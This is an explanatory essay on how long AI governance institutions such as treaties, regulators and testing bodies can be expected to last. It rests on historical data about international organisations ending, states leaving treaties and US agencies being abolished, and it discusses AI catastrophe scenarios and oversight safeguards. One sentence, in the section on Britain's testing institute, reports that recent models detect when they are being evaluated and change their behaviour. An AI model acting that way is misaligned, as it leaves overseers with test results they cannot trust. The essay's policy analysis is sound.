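# Judging whether AI governance institutions will last long enough to keep risk low

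## What a safety declaration would require of institutions

AI governance institutions are the treaties, laws, regulators, inspectorates and testing bodies that limit what AI developers or states may do, or check what they do. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and the British government institute that tests the most capable models. Almost all of them are only a few years old. One reason for having them is the worry that AI systems much more capable than today's could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

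People who worry about a catastrophe from advanced AI often divide the future into an acute risk period and a safer period after it. During the acute risk period, advanced AI could plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe for humanity in any given year. A safety declaration would be a public judgment, by a government, an international body or a group of experts, that this period is over. Some of these judgments would be correct only as long as institutions kept working, perhaps for decades, through elections, recessions and wars. How far to trust such a judgment depends on how long comparable institutions have lasted and what happened to them under strain.

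### Why anyone would want to declare the danger over

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used the phrase "acute risk period" early on (MIRI, 2017). It argued that nobody can yet say with confidence what a good long-run future looks like, so humanity needs a "stable period" in which to work it out. Humanity cannot have one while artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across the board) might cause a catastrophe within a few decades, because people who make irreversible decisions under such time pressure will probably make them badly. The acute risk period therefore has to end first. MIRI expected a technology to end it, developed with the help of a deliberately limited AI system. That plan relies less on treaties than most, though someone would presumably still have to operate the technology and keep control of it.

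Restrictions also have drawbacks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) might learn to prevent. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. He also fears that a pause presented as brief could become a permanent ban. Anyone persuaded by this will want a recognised point at which the restrictions can end, which a safety declaration would provide.

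### Two grounds for a declaration

A safety declaration could rest on the claim that the danger has gone, or on the claim that the danger remains and institutions hold it down. Only the second claim requires asking who maintains those institutions.

After a safety declaration, governments can close the inspectorates and lift the limits only if the danger itself has gone. If institutions are holding the danger down, closing them brings it back, so a declaration on this ground cannot deliver the end to restrictions that made it attractive. It might even weaken the institutions it relies on, because once officials have announced that the danger is over, a finance ministry has an obvious reason to ask why it still pays for the inspectors.

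The grounds also differ in how risk adds up. Bostrom cites a model by Binder that compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with a background risk that accumulates over time. The one-off risk is over once the launch has gone safely and no further system poses a threat. But a world that relies on institutions faces a background risk every year, even if good institutions keep it small in any one year.

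The second ground need not last forever. Olle Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, describes a moratorium that stays in force either indefinitely or until developers can guarantee that it is safe to proceed. In the latter case, the institutions have to last only until the danger has gone, which might take twenty years or two hundred.

### Which ways of surviving need institutions to last

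*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity might survive AI into four and requires each to work for a few thousand years. Its definitions show fairly clearly where endurance matters.

| Survival story | What keeps humanity alive | Must institutions last? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | No |
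| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | Yes, for as long as the research remains possible |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Only if someone must compel developers to build them that way |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals | Yes, for as long as such systems can exist |

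Cappelen and colleagues say a ban has to be an "equilibrium", which roughly means an arrangement that the parties have no sufficient reason to abandon. This is hard to achieve when each government and company stands to gain from building the forbidden technology while everyone shares the risk. The mildest ban they consider would permit current systems and forbid more powerful ones. They expect the line between the two to be fuzzy, so the ban could erode in small steps. They find precedents for a disaster turning people against a technology. The Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made new reactors much harder to build. But they concede that none of these reactions has steered a technology for a thousand years.

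Bostrom fears the opposite, that when the date for lifting a ban arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may have their own reasons to do the same. He thinks competition between several actors would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. If he is right, a ban could last a very long time, but mainly under a concentration of authority that many people would consider dangerous in itself.

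Every oversight safeguard that Cappelen and colleagues examine depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a shutdown switch or a regulation, so small chances of failure add up across many systems and many years. The danger also fluctuates, because a new capability may appear before anyone knows how to control it. Development has no natural stopping point, because researchers go on to build stronger systems as long as the ones in use seem safe.

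If alignment is difficult and expensive, a safety declaration that rests on having solved it could still depend on a regulator, because every new developer would have to do it properly, including those in a hurry. Häggström allows that alignment might turn out to be easy, or even happen by default, in which case nobody would need to enforce anything.

A few thousand years is a very demanding standard, and a judge who thinks institutions are needed only temporarily could reasonably ask for much less. The main objection is that danger may fluctuate, since each advance might bring a new hazard and prolong the need for institutions. A safety declaration would at least have to state the period it covers and what its makers expect to have changed by the end of it.

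The four stories also work as layers of protection, since humanity survives if any one of them comes true. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which each layer has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The condition that earlier layers have failed matters because the layers may not be independent. A ban and a system of oversight would depend on many of the same governments, and a crisis that broke the ban could also disable the overseers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards. If oversight had only a 20% chance of working after a ban collapsed, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

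### What it means for an institution to last

The usual measure of endurance is the hazard rate, the chance that an institution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the rate is 2% a year, about 67 of 100 institutions remain after twenty years, because 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times is roughly 0.67. This example assumes a constant rate, as Bostrom does for human mortality in his simplest models. Real institutions may be most likely to end when they are young, or may become more likely to end as their founders' reasons lose force. Turning a hazard rate into a probability of catastrophe takes further assumptions.

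A hazard rate also depends on what counts as an ending. An institution has a name, a legal mandate and a working function, and it can lose one while keeping the others. Termination is the formal end of an institution through abolition, expiry, merger or replacement. Weakening is the loss of powers, staff, access or independence while the institution still exists in name. Withdrawal is a state's lawful exit from a treaty or organisation that continues without it. A hazard rate that counts only terminations will make institutions look healthier than they are, because an agency with no inspectors still counts as surviving. It can also overstate failure when a merger ends an institution's name but the same people carry on the same work.

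The legal form of a mandate affects how easily someone can undo it. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), protections in statutes take longer to introduce than those in administrative measures, but are harder to revoke and last longer. Canada's route for challenging automated decisions rests on a directive that the executive can amend, while the European Union put similar duties into legislation. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from a handful of young cases, and in one of them a disclosure measure that rested on executive action persisted across administrations. A statute doesn't guarantee that a function will be carried out, either. The European Union has already amended its law to defer the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027.

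An institution can also perform a function with little mandate behind it. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that Britain's testing institute has no statute of its own and that its access to companies' models can be revoked. Rost also writes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A testing body could therefore keep its name, mandate, budget and staff while its results became less informative each year.

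### Three shocks and four questions

Anyone judging whether an institution will last needs to know how it has held up under shocks, which come mainly from changes of leadership, economic crises and geopolitical ruptures. Survival through quiet years is weak evidence that it will last.

A change of leadership hands an institution to people who did not create it and may have campaigned against it. They can amend a directive, leave posts empty or appoint a director who doubts the mission, often without a legislature's approval. An economic crisis shrinks budgets and makes any rule that slows growth look expensive. Bostrom suggests that a pause on AI could itself lead to a recession, in which case the institution would have helped cause the crisis that threatens it. Geopolitical rupture does the most damage to agreements between states, because a government that suspects a rival of running a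 covert programme has a strong reason to start one. Bostrom also lists the danger that an exemption for national security pushes AI work from civilian laboratories into military ones, which are less transparent. These shocks can also coincide, as when a war brings down both an economy and a government.

After each shock a judge would want to know four things:

1. Did the institution survive?
2. Did it keep its powers, along with the staff and access it needs to use them?
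3. Did its members, and the companies under its rules, still comply?
4. If the shock destroyed anything, did a replacement arrive in time?

Compliance doesn't always follow an institution's legal status. States may keep observing a treaty's limits after it has expired, and companies may ignore a regulator that is legally intact. For AI, compliance matters most among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A single frontier developer outside the rules could be enough to undo the benefit of the others' compliance. "In time" means before someone can exploit the gap, which might be several years for a slow-moving hazard but could be a few months for AI.

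The last question is close to what Rost calls institutional resilience. A resilient arrangement loses function gradually under stress instead of collapsing, and no single failure brings it all down. He rates the American system for overseeing sentencing software as adequate on this measure, because many jurisdictions choose among several tools independently. That redundancy also means that no body oversees the whole country. His method is useful too, because asking the same six questions of six very different arrangements makes it harder to choose a flattering criterion for each. The ratings are still one analyst's judgments, as he acknowledges, and answering the four questions above will also involve judgment.

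### Why older institutions serve as evidence, and how they could mislead

No AI institution has existed for twenty years, so anyone estimating a hazard rate over that period has to use evidence from arms treaties, environmental agreements and safety regulators. Such comparisons are already common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, is largely in private hands, and is developing quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas even if the two technologies are not closely alike.

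That defence only partly applies to endurance, because an estimate of how long AI institutions will last does depend on their resemblance to past cases. But the governments need to be alike more than the technologies do. Elections, budget crises and quarrels between great powers affect an AI inspectorate much as they affect any other, which is the best reason to take the older record seriously.

The pace of AI development is a reason for caution. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed regulators and standards that improved with experience, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as a substantial reason to doubt catastrophic predictions. It adds that institutions may improve and still fall behind the technology they have to control. An AI regulator could do well on all four questions by the standards of an older field and still be too slow for AI.

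The other difference is how much harm a single lapse could do. An aviation regulator that misses a fault can investigate the crash and change the rules, and most institutions with good reputations have had such second chances. Some AI accidents would also allow a second chance, and Cappelen and colleagues think a bad enough one might finally produce a ban. The catastrophe that defines the acute risk period would not allow one. In most fields, an institution that worked for 39 years out of 40 would count as a success, but anyone judging an AI governance institution would also have to ask what developers could have built during the year it failed.

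## How often international organizations end and states leave treaties

Political scientists have counted how many of the international organisations that governments have founded since 1815 have ended, and how often states left the ones that survived. These counts give a rough first estimate of the hazard rate for an AI treaty or an international AI inspectorate, which would also depend on agreement between states.

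### How many organisations have ended

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) tracks 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended. The study includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets.

That definition leaves out bilateral treaties and bodies that existing organisations create. A panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly, for example, would not appear in the dataset. Such bodies may be less likely to last, since Shanks and colleagues found that they ended at a significantly higher rate than other organisations between 1981 and 1992.

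States replaced 61 of the 218 with a successor, dissolved 58, let 48 fall into disuse and merged 40 into other organisations. Four ended when their founding treaties expired, and it is unclear how the remaining few ended. Replacements and mergers make up nearly half the cases, and in these some of the work probably continued elsewhere. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) excludes them for this reason. It counts 136 of 532 organisations as having ended by 2014, an average of about 0.7% of existing organisations a year.

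The right count for a safety declaration depends on how good the successor organizations were and whether they arrived in time. The League of Nations had a successor ready when it dissolved in April 1946, but by then its membership had fallen from 58 states to 23 and it had failed to prevent a world war.

Endings cluster in periods of upheaval. The table gives Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures for five decades, with each decade's loss converted into a constant yearly rate.

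| Decade | Share of existing organisations that ended | Equivalent hazard rate per year | Main shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1910s | 19.0% | 2.1% | First World War |
| 1930s | 25.4% | 2.9% | Great Depression, approach of war |
| 1940s | 29.0% | 3.4% | Second World War |
| 1980s | 5.1% | 0.5% | None on this scale |
| 1990s | 17.7% | 1.9% | End of the Cold War |

At these rates, an organisation that existed in 1980 had about a 78% chance of lasting until 2000, while one that existed in 1930 had about a 53% chance of lasting until 1950. An estimate of the hazard rate based only on the 1980s would have been wrong about the 1990s by a factor of more than three.

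Organisations are also most vulnerable when young. About half of those that ended did so within twenty years of their founding, which is roughly one in five of all 561 organisations. The risk falls after about thirty years and levels off at around fifty. A follow-up paper, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), found that youth was especially dangerous when a large shock arrived. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ended, about twice the rate for all organisations. But from 1989 to 1998, around the end of the Cold War, only 10% of the young ones ended, against 18% overall, perhaps because the older ones included alliances that had lost their enemy. Almost every AI institution is still less than ten years old, so the 1940s are the more worrying precedent.

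### What kind of organisation lasts

Over the two centuries, 28% of organisations with worldwide membership ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. Organisations with many members were also more likely to survive, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that this may be because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them.

Survival also varies with an organisation's subject. Security organisations have been more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, which set standards or support research. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, the First World War ended two of the 19 technical ones and both of the security ones, though these numbers are tiny. The International Telecommunication Union (1865), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (1875) survived both world wars and still operate.

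Several things help technical organisations last. People need post and common measures even in wartime, and a state that has built its own rules around an international standard would find it expensive to change them. The stakes are usually low, so rivals have little reason to fight over the organisation. When a technical organisation ends, states often replace it with another that does similar work, which they usually don't do for security organisations.

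An AI institution could belong in either group. A body that agreed on common methods for testing models would look technical, and one that limited what the strongest states could build would look like a security organisation. Work can also move from one group to the other. A European organisation founded in 1882 standardised railway rolling stock so that trains could cross borders. This task looked purely technical until the First World War, when governments mobilised troops by rail on a large scale. France and Germany then competed for control of the organisation, which stayed practically deadlocked until it dissolved in 1938. Model testing could become contested in the same way if governments came to see the results as military intelligence.

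### Organisations that exist but barely function

The railway organisation counts as a survivor of the First World War, which shows how much a count of endings can miss. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats an organisation as defunct only after ten years without activity, so one can be idle for almost that long and still count as surviving.

The political scientist Julia Gray (2018) argued that, besides living and dead international organisations, there are "zombies", which persist in name with minimal activity. Some later revive, as the Arab Maghreb Union did. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its rotating presidency, and resumed its activities in 2012. Gray found that the vitality of trade organisations depended on the quality of their staff and on the staff's freedom to act without waiting for instructions from member states.

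A member can also disable part of an organisation without leaving it. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeal body and has delayed or withheld its dues to UN bodies. Neither action counts as a termination or a withdrawal. An empty appeals panel or unpaid dues might damage an AI inspectorate as much as abolition would, while attracting far less attention.

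### How often states leave

States rarely withdraw from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. It finds no rising trend, even though the number of organisations has grown. About 90% of threats to leave do not lead to withdrawal. Roughly half of the states that leave later return, though von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2024 article puts the share at 40%.

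Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted 1,547 denunciations of and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counted 572 unilateral treaty exits between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications.

The totals differ mainly because the authors define leaving differently. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only exits from organisations, so they omit the many exits from treaties that create no organisation, which the other two include. Helfer counts every notice, including those from groups of states that abandon an outdated treaty together. Schmidt found 1,430 withdrawals of all kinds in the UN's treaty register, close to Helfer's total, but kept only those in which one state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt's narrower count is probably more relevant to an AI treaty, since the main fear is that one government will leave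 while its rivals are still observing the limits.

Dividing exits by ratifications gives under 0.8% for Schmidt and nearly 5% for Helfer. These percentages aren't comparable, because Helfer's data cover about twice as many treaties but fewer than half as many ratifications. Neither is a hazard rate, since a ratification may have been in force for one year or for sixty. Helfer also found that only 3.5% of the 5,416 treaties that states concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member. The share was 14% among treaties from the first five years after the war, which states had had the longest time to leave.

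All of these counts have gaps. Schmidt's data omit governments that stop obeying a treaty without giving notice, and Helfer excludes bilateral treaties. An arms treaty can also expire without anyone leaving it, as New START did in 2026.

Withdrawals cluster in time, as endings do. The first peak, from 1935 to 1940, came when the Axis powers and several other countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization. The second, from 1949 to 1952, came when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO. Such quarrels are a common-cause failure for international safeguards, because one dispute can disable several of them. If a great power left a treaty on AI over a wider dispute, it might well leave the body that monitored compliance in the same month.

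### Whether low exit rates reflect undemanding treaties

Low exit rates would be more reassuring if the treaties required governments to do things they would rather not do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments tend to sign agreements that require little beyond what they already intended to do. If so, good compliance and rare exits are very weak evidence of how a more demanding treaty would fare. A limit on frontier AI development would be demanding by design, because it would stop companies and armies from building something they wanted.

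The survival record fits this objection fairly well. Most of the long-lived organisations deal with technical matters such as postage, telegraphy and measurement, which are useful to everyone and threaten nobody's power. The oldest, the commission that governs navigation on the Rhine, is an exception. It dates from 1815 and still operates, although control of the river mattered a great deal to rival powers. The evidence on withdrawals is harder to interpret. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, and Dijkstra and Ghassim (2024) also find no link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), however, find that organisations with more authority lose more members. Even a firm finding of no link would not settle the question, because governments choose what to join. A government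 that expects a powerful inspectorate to hurt it can refuse to sign, and so would never be counted as withdrawing.

The International Whaling Commission is a somewhat better test, because it became far more demanding after its members joined. In 1982 they agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Canada left that year, and Iceland left in 1992. Japan announced its exit in 2018, after years of lobbying against the ban. Helfer notes that Iceland and other whaling states set up a rival commission. Iceland rejoined the original one in 2002. The commission still exists, and its remaining members may find agreement easier with fewer whaling states, but several of the countries the ban was meant to restrain left.

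Schmidt's main result counts against the more sweeping claim that treaties are empty formalities, because it shows that members react when a state leaves one. Schmidt compared how the remaining members and similar outsiders behaved towards the departing state. Over the next seven years, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer of the treaties to which that state already belonged. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. Outsiders did not change their behaviour. After exits from security and economic treaties, the remaining members also joined fewer of the departing state's treaties on other subjects.

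Leaving therefore hurts a government's standing in future treaty negotiations, though fairly modestly. That might make a government hesitate to leave a commodity study group it was tired of paying for, but it probably wouldn't stop one that believed the next generation of AI would decide which country dominated the century.

Negotiators can make a treaty harder to leave, but Helfer describes a trade-off. Easy exit persuades more states to join and may persuade them to accept deeper commitments, since each can leave if the agreement turns out badly. It also gives every member a reason to invest less in an agreement that others may abandon. Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and nobody else may overrule that decision. North Korea used an exit right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI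 treaty with a similar clause would attract more signatures but would offer little protection against a member determined to race.

### When the leaver is indispensable

Most withdrawals do little to shorten an organisation's life. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no clear increase in an organisation's risk of ending after one or even several members leave. States that leave have often diverged from the other members, who may cooperate more easily without them.

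Founding members are the exception, because when one leaves, the estimated risk that the organisation ends in the following year is about five times as high, though the margin of error is very wide. The departure may also be a symptom of decline rather than a cause. Members were leaving the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both.

The results for economically powerful members look much more reassuring. Of the 51 organisations that lost one, five ended. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, and all 12 survived. The statistical model suggests that a powerful member's departure protects an organisation, but this estimate is too extreme to take at face value. It implies that the risk of ending in the following year is practically zero, which is what such a model produces when the sample happens to contain no endings in that year. Von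 Borzyskowski and Vabulas caution that a powerful state's exit will not always leave an organisation stronger.

Survival is a weak test for an institution that has to control something. The organisations that did not survive are more informative, and several of them tried to manage the market for a commodity. The International Tin Council existed to hold up the price of tin. In 1982 two of its founders, the United States and Brazil, declined to join the renewed agreement. Demand was already falling, producers outside the council kept selling, and by 1985 it could no longer support the price. It ended in 1990. The International Bauxite Association lost Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, and later dissolved for lack of members and money.

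A limit on frontier AI would have the same weakness as these commodity agreements, because it would work only if it covered nearly everyone able to build frontier AI. Few states have companies at the frontier. If one of those states left, the organisation could keep its secretariat, its budget and a hundred other members, and still count as surviving in the datasets, while doing nothing to limit the most dangerous development.

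An organisation that survives the loss of a powerful member may still be much weaker. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay at first. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries followed by 2017. Such chains of withdrawals are unusual, but the departure of a powerful state makes them more likely.

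Any expectation that states will return after leaving should also specify how soon. The United States rejoined six of the 12 organisations it had left. Its absences, measured from the announcement of withdrawal, ranged from five years at the International Labour Organization to 52 at a council for marine research, with a median of 14. A gap of that length did no irreparable harm to marine research, but in AI it would cover many generations of models.

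### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies, an unprecedented list. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that it is less drastic than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. About half of the 66 are UN bodies. Many of the others are forums, funds or coalitions that have no secretariat or do not have states as members. The list also includes the UN University, which has no member states.

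In early 2026, most of these departures were still plans. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, during which a government can change its mind. A notice sent in January 2026 with a one-year wait would take effect in January 2027. Two larger departures are separate from this list. The United States has already left the WHO, and its exit from UNESCO, announced in 2025, is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. It had left UNESCO twice before and returned both times.

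The memorandum leaves out the UN itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. Powerful states seem to stay in organisations they can steer. This suggests that an AI institution could keep a leading AI power as a member by giving it a large say in decisions. But if that member can steer the institution, the institution may be unable to restrain it.

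A powerful state's departure can have both benefits and drawbacks, as the United States' exit from the WHO shows. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that negotiators might not have agreed on such a broad and binding pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part. But the treaty may cover fewer countries as a result, and the WHO will have less money and expertise. A pandemic treaty can still improve disease surveillance in many other places without the United States, whereas an AI treaty without it would miss several of the most important AI companies.

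### Staff, flexibility and independent income

An organisation's design may affect how it copes with shocks. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) examined 150 organisations and treated outright endings separately from replacements and mergers. Only the size of the secretariat explained which organisations ended outright, and those with many staff were more likely to survive. Organisations with weaker institutions, and those whose members wanted different things, were more likely to be replaced by a successor.

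Flexibility made no detectable difference to whether an organisation survived. Debre and Dijkstra looked at withdrawal and amendment clauses, how precisely the treaty defined its obligations, and whether members could decide by majority vote, all of which they had expected to help an organisation adapt. A sample of 150 could easily miss a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a well-drafted amendment clause will save a treaty.

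Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that the finding on staff may reflect powerful states giving large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep. In that case, hiring more people would not make an unwanted organisation last. Staff also have their own reasons to keep an organisation going. Some theorists expect officials who have finished their original task to look for new ones, so an AI body could last for decades while its work moved away from the danger that justified it.

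Income that does not depend on governments can help an organisation survive a bad period. The International Bureau of Education had few staff and little money when the Second World War stopped its conferences. It began sending books to prisoners of war, which it paid for by issuing postal stamps, and had distributed more than 600,000 by the end of the war. The European Commission for the Danube collected tolls from ships and could borrow from private lenders, which kept it solvent through a war in 1866 and again during the Great Depression, but Germany declared it dissolved in 1940. Fee income might likewise protect an AI inspectorate from budget cuts by hostile governments, but not from a great power determined to close it.

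### Economic crises

Technical organisations usually last, but 29% of them ended between 1929 and 1938, during the Great Depression, a higher share than in the period around either world war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks an acute lack of funding is a plausible reason. Smaller financial problems can also lead states to leave. Canada left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, and Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and owed annual dues of about $550,000. Seychelles rejoined once its finances had improved.

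Financial crises since 1970 seem to have helped international organisations survive. Among 448 organisations that existed at some point between 1970 and 2014, those whose members went through more crises were less likely to end. In the model behind this result, an organisation has about an 86% chance of reaching its sixtieth year if its members have no crises, and about a 97% chance if they have six or seven a year between them. Currency crises account for most of the effect, probably because they spread easily across borders and give governments a reason to act together. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, looked nearly irrelevant in the mid-2000s, but the crash of 2008 brought it new borrowers and much more money.

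This protection seems to depend on the kind of organisation. The effect is large for those with an economic mandate, but researchers have found none for those that deal only with security, social or technical matters. An AI inspectorate could do little to help a finance ministry during a run on the currency. If Bostrom is right that a pause on AI could cause a recession, ministers might think that closing the inspectorate would help the economy recover. The inspectorate would then be more like the technical organisations of the 1930s than the International Monetary Fund in 2008.

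## United States agencies: abolition since 1946, and the weakening of the aviation regulator

A government can close one of its own regulators without asking any other country, so domestic institutions might not last as long as international ones. Many of the AI institutions that can inspect or penalise a company are domestic. The best evidence on how long such bodies last comes from the United States, where political scientists long believed that government agencies are almost never abolished.

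### How often agencies end

Much of the support for that belief came from Herbert Kaufman's book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman listed the organisations inside the main executive departments in 1923 and looked for them again in 1973. Of the 175 on the earlier list, 27 (about 15%) had gone, which is a hazard rate of roughly 0.3% a year.

Later authors report Kaufman's result differently. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, writes that 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which would be only 6%. The 421 include 246 organisations that Kaufman found only on the 1973 list. These all existed in 1973, so they should not count towards an estimate of how often agencies end.

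Even 15% is too low, because Kaufman's two snapshots miss every agency that appeared after 1923 and vanished before 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 federal organisations that began between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, so neither snapshot could include them. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman also left out everything outside the executive departments, including the independent regulatory commissions. He admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

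Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their founding. He included agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual, except for advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 (59%) had ended, although the article's abstract says 62%. Dividing the endings by the total years the agencies were at risk gives an average hazard rate of about 3.9% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's. If Lewis's rate were constant, fewer than half of a group of agencies would remain after twenty years.

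The terminations in these data are often reorganisations. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if it changed its name, location and functions while some of the staff and work carried on. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The National Biological Service lost its independence in the same period, but most of its people and work moved to the Geological Survey. But when Congress cut off the Bureau of Mines' money in 1995, more than 1,200 people lost their jobs and most of the bureau's functions ended within three months.

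The figure of 59% therefore overstates how often the government stopped doing an agency's work. Lewis still thinks reorganisations matter, because an agency's position in the government helps determine who can influence it. An AI inspectorate that moved into a ministry for economic growth might keep its inspectors but answer to a minister who wanted fewer inspections.

### Elections, wars and executive orders

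Lewis then estimated how an agency's circumstances change its hazard rate, using a statistical model that compares agencies of the same age. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government, since an agency's defenders then had no branch from which to protect it. War made the hazard about two and a half times as high. Agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those based on executive action.

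These effects multiply in the model. An agency that rests on an executive order, under a hostile president whose party also controls Congress, faces nearly seven times the hazard of an agency with a statute, under a president from its founders' party and a divided government. The American centre that tests AI models has no founding statute, which puts it among the more exposed agencies on that factor.

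Lewis attributes the war result to presidents rearranging the government to mobilise for a conflict, so many of these endings were probably transfers. His war years also include all of 1965 to 1975, when much else was changing in Washington, so the result may partly reflect those other changes.

Governments also close agencies that their own party created. Of the New Deal organisations that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress. Several were relief agencies, whose work ran out as unemployment fell. Boin and colleagues found no clear link between how long an organisation lasted and whether its founders had given it an expiry date, and some organisations outlasted the date they were given.

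### Age, deficits and unemployment

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician who has created an agency and must decide whether to keep it. The politician learns about the agency mainly from occasional bad news, such as a scandal or an accident. Closing the agency is costly and almost impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence after an early failure. This differs from the older view that agencies are most fragile at birth and grow safer each year as they gain allies.

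In this model, the hazard of abolition starts at zero, rises as failures accumulate at the worse agencies, and then falls because the politician has closed the worst ones and the rest have built up good records. Some agencies fail so rarely that the politician never closes them.

The data broadly fit this pattern but don't show exactly when the danger peaks. Carpenter and Lewis examined 398 agencies after excluding temporary ones. They give the most dangerous age as five years in their abstract but twelve in their conclusion. In the version of their analysis that assumes least about the shape of the curve, the second and fifth years are nearly tied for the highest risk. Most AI institutions are now in this dangerous period. They also exist to prevent one rare catastrophe, so under the model, a politician who learns from visible failures will learn very little about them until it is too late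 to act.

Agencies were less likely to be abolished when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians usually present closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis explain this by the cost of closing an agency. The government has to pay for severance and relocation, set up whatever takes over the remaining duties, and often win over the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. When Republicans proposed to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of the programmes would continue anyway. She cited an earlier estimate that abolition would save only $3.5 million, the cost of her own office and staff.

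The finding about deficits is less secure than the ones about party control. Governments with a surplus may close small agencies to build larger ones, as happened when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four narcotics agencies. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect of the deficit shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models.

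High unemployment, by contrast, went with more closures, which Carpenter and Lewis had not expected. A recession usually raises both unemployment and the deficit, so the two effects partly offset each other. On their estimates, a recession that added three percentage points to unemployment and $100 billion to the deficit, in 1995 prices, would raise an agency's hazard by about a fifth, much less than a hostile president would. An economic crisis may harm agencies more through budget cuts than through abolition, but Carpenter and Lewis deliberately left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective. They considered such cases rare and often a prelude to formal abolition.

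### Designing an agency to resist presidents

Congress has often tried to insulate agencies from future presidents. An insulated agency is hard for a president or minister to direct. Its leaders may serve fixed terms, for instance, or the law may limit how many board members can come from one party. Some can also send budget requests to Congress without the usual White House review.

Lewis (2004) found in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that such agencies lasted longer. The table gives some of his estimates of an agency's chance of surviving fifty years. It includes one feature of an agency's function, because regulators were unusually durable whatever their design.

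| Feature of the agency | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Chance without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
| Regulates private activity | 48% | 25% |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | About 35% | About 25% |

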